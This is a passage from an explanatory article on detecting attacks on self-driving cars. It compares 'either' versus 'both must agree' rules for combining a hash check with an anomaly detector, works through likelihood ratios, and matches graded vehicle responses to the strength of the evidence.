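- Both must agree: the miss rate is 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), and false alarms are extremely rare, because two would have to occur at nearly the same time.

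Suppose the hash check misses 1% of file changes because it detects them too late, and raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours. The anomaly detector misses 10% of attacks that affect the car's behaviour, and raises 0.004 false alarms an hour. Each misses every attack outside its reach:

| | Either is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Misses: swapped label, normal driving | 1% | 100% |
| Misses: blinded camera | 10% | 100% |
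| Misses: altered file that makes the car swerve | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| False alarms | One per 250 hours | Practically none |

Requiring these two detectors to agree is therefore a bad general rule. The rule works better for detectors that should both pick up the same attack, such as a camera and a LiDAR monitoring the road ahead.

If either the hash check or the anomaly detector can trigger the fallback, the car keeps the coverage of both. But almost all the false alarms come from the anomaly detector, so the car would have roughly that detector's false-alarm rate, and the needless stops would cause harm.

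The rule for combining the detectors also affects the delay. If either detector can trigger the fallback, the delay depends on the faster one, but if both must agree, the car has to wait for the slower one. In the second case, if an edit makes the car swerve, the car could wait up to five seconds for a hash check while it is already leaving its lane.

The assumption of independence is optimistic here as well. If both detectors run on the same computer, an attacker who takes it over can suppress the alarms from both, so the real miss rate could be far higher than m₁ · m₂. Running the detectors on separate control units would make it harder to suppress both.

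Tsai and colleagues tested their two detectors on different attacks, so their results can't show how often one would catch attacks the other misses. Their second dataset contains synchronised recordings of normal driving and software attacks. If these include the same measurements as the laser recordings, running the anomaly detector on the second dataset would be an easy first comparison.

### Matching the response to the evidence

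The car can respond to alarms differently depending on how strong the evidence of an attack is. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs during an attack than without one. Multiplying the prior odds of an attack by this ratio gives the updated odds.

On the less favourable figures, the laser detector flags 89.4% of attack samples and 21.7% of normal ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4. If the odds that an attack is under way are one in a million, a single flag raises them to about four in a million. Five independent flags would raise them to about one in 840, but correlated flags would raise them much less. With the invented error rates above, a hash mismatch during an hour of driving has a likelihood ratio of about 99,000, which raises the same one-in-a-million odds to about one in ten.

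Whether that justifies a response depends on what the response costs. It is worth responding when:

odds of an attack > harm from a needless response / harm prevented in a real attack

Switching to a good backup module does little harm if the alarm is false. If that harm is a thousandth of what the switch would prevent in a real attack, odds of one in ten are more than enough. Braking hard on a motorway is far more dangerous, so it needs much stronger evidence. That suggests responses like these:

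| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A hash mismatch that a second reading confirms | Switch to the backup module, restore the file and look for the cause |
| A first anomaly alarm | Slow down slightly, keep a larger distance and rely less on the suspect sensor |
| A lasting anomaly that an independent sensor confirms | Disconnect the suspect sensor and drive to the next safe stopping place |
| The car is clearly not following its steering commands | Brake immediately |

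The system responds firmly to a hash mismatch, even though the car may be driving normally, because the altered file could cause harm at the next junction. It responds mildly to the first anomaly alarm because that alarm is probably false.

A car running a poisoned model may have no evidence to act on. The manufacturer might notice the problem only when several cars miss the same stop sign, and would then have to withdraw the model even though its digest is correct in every car.
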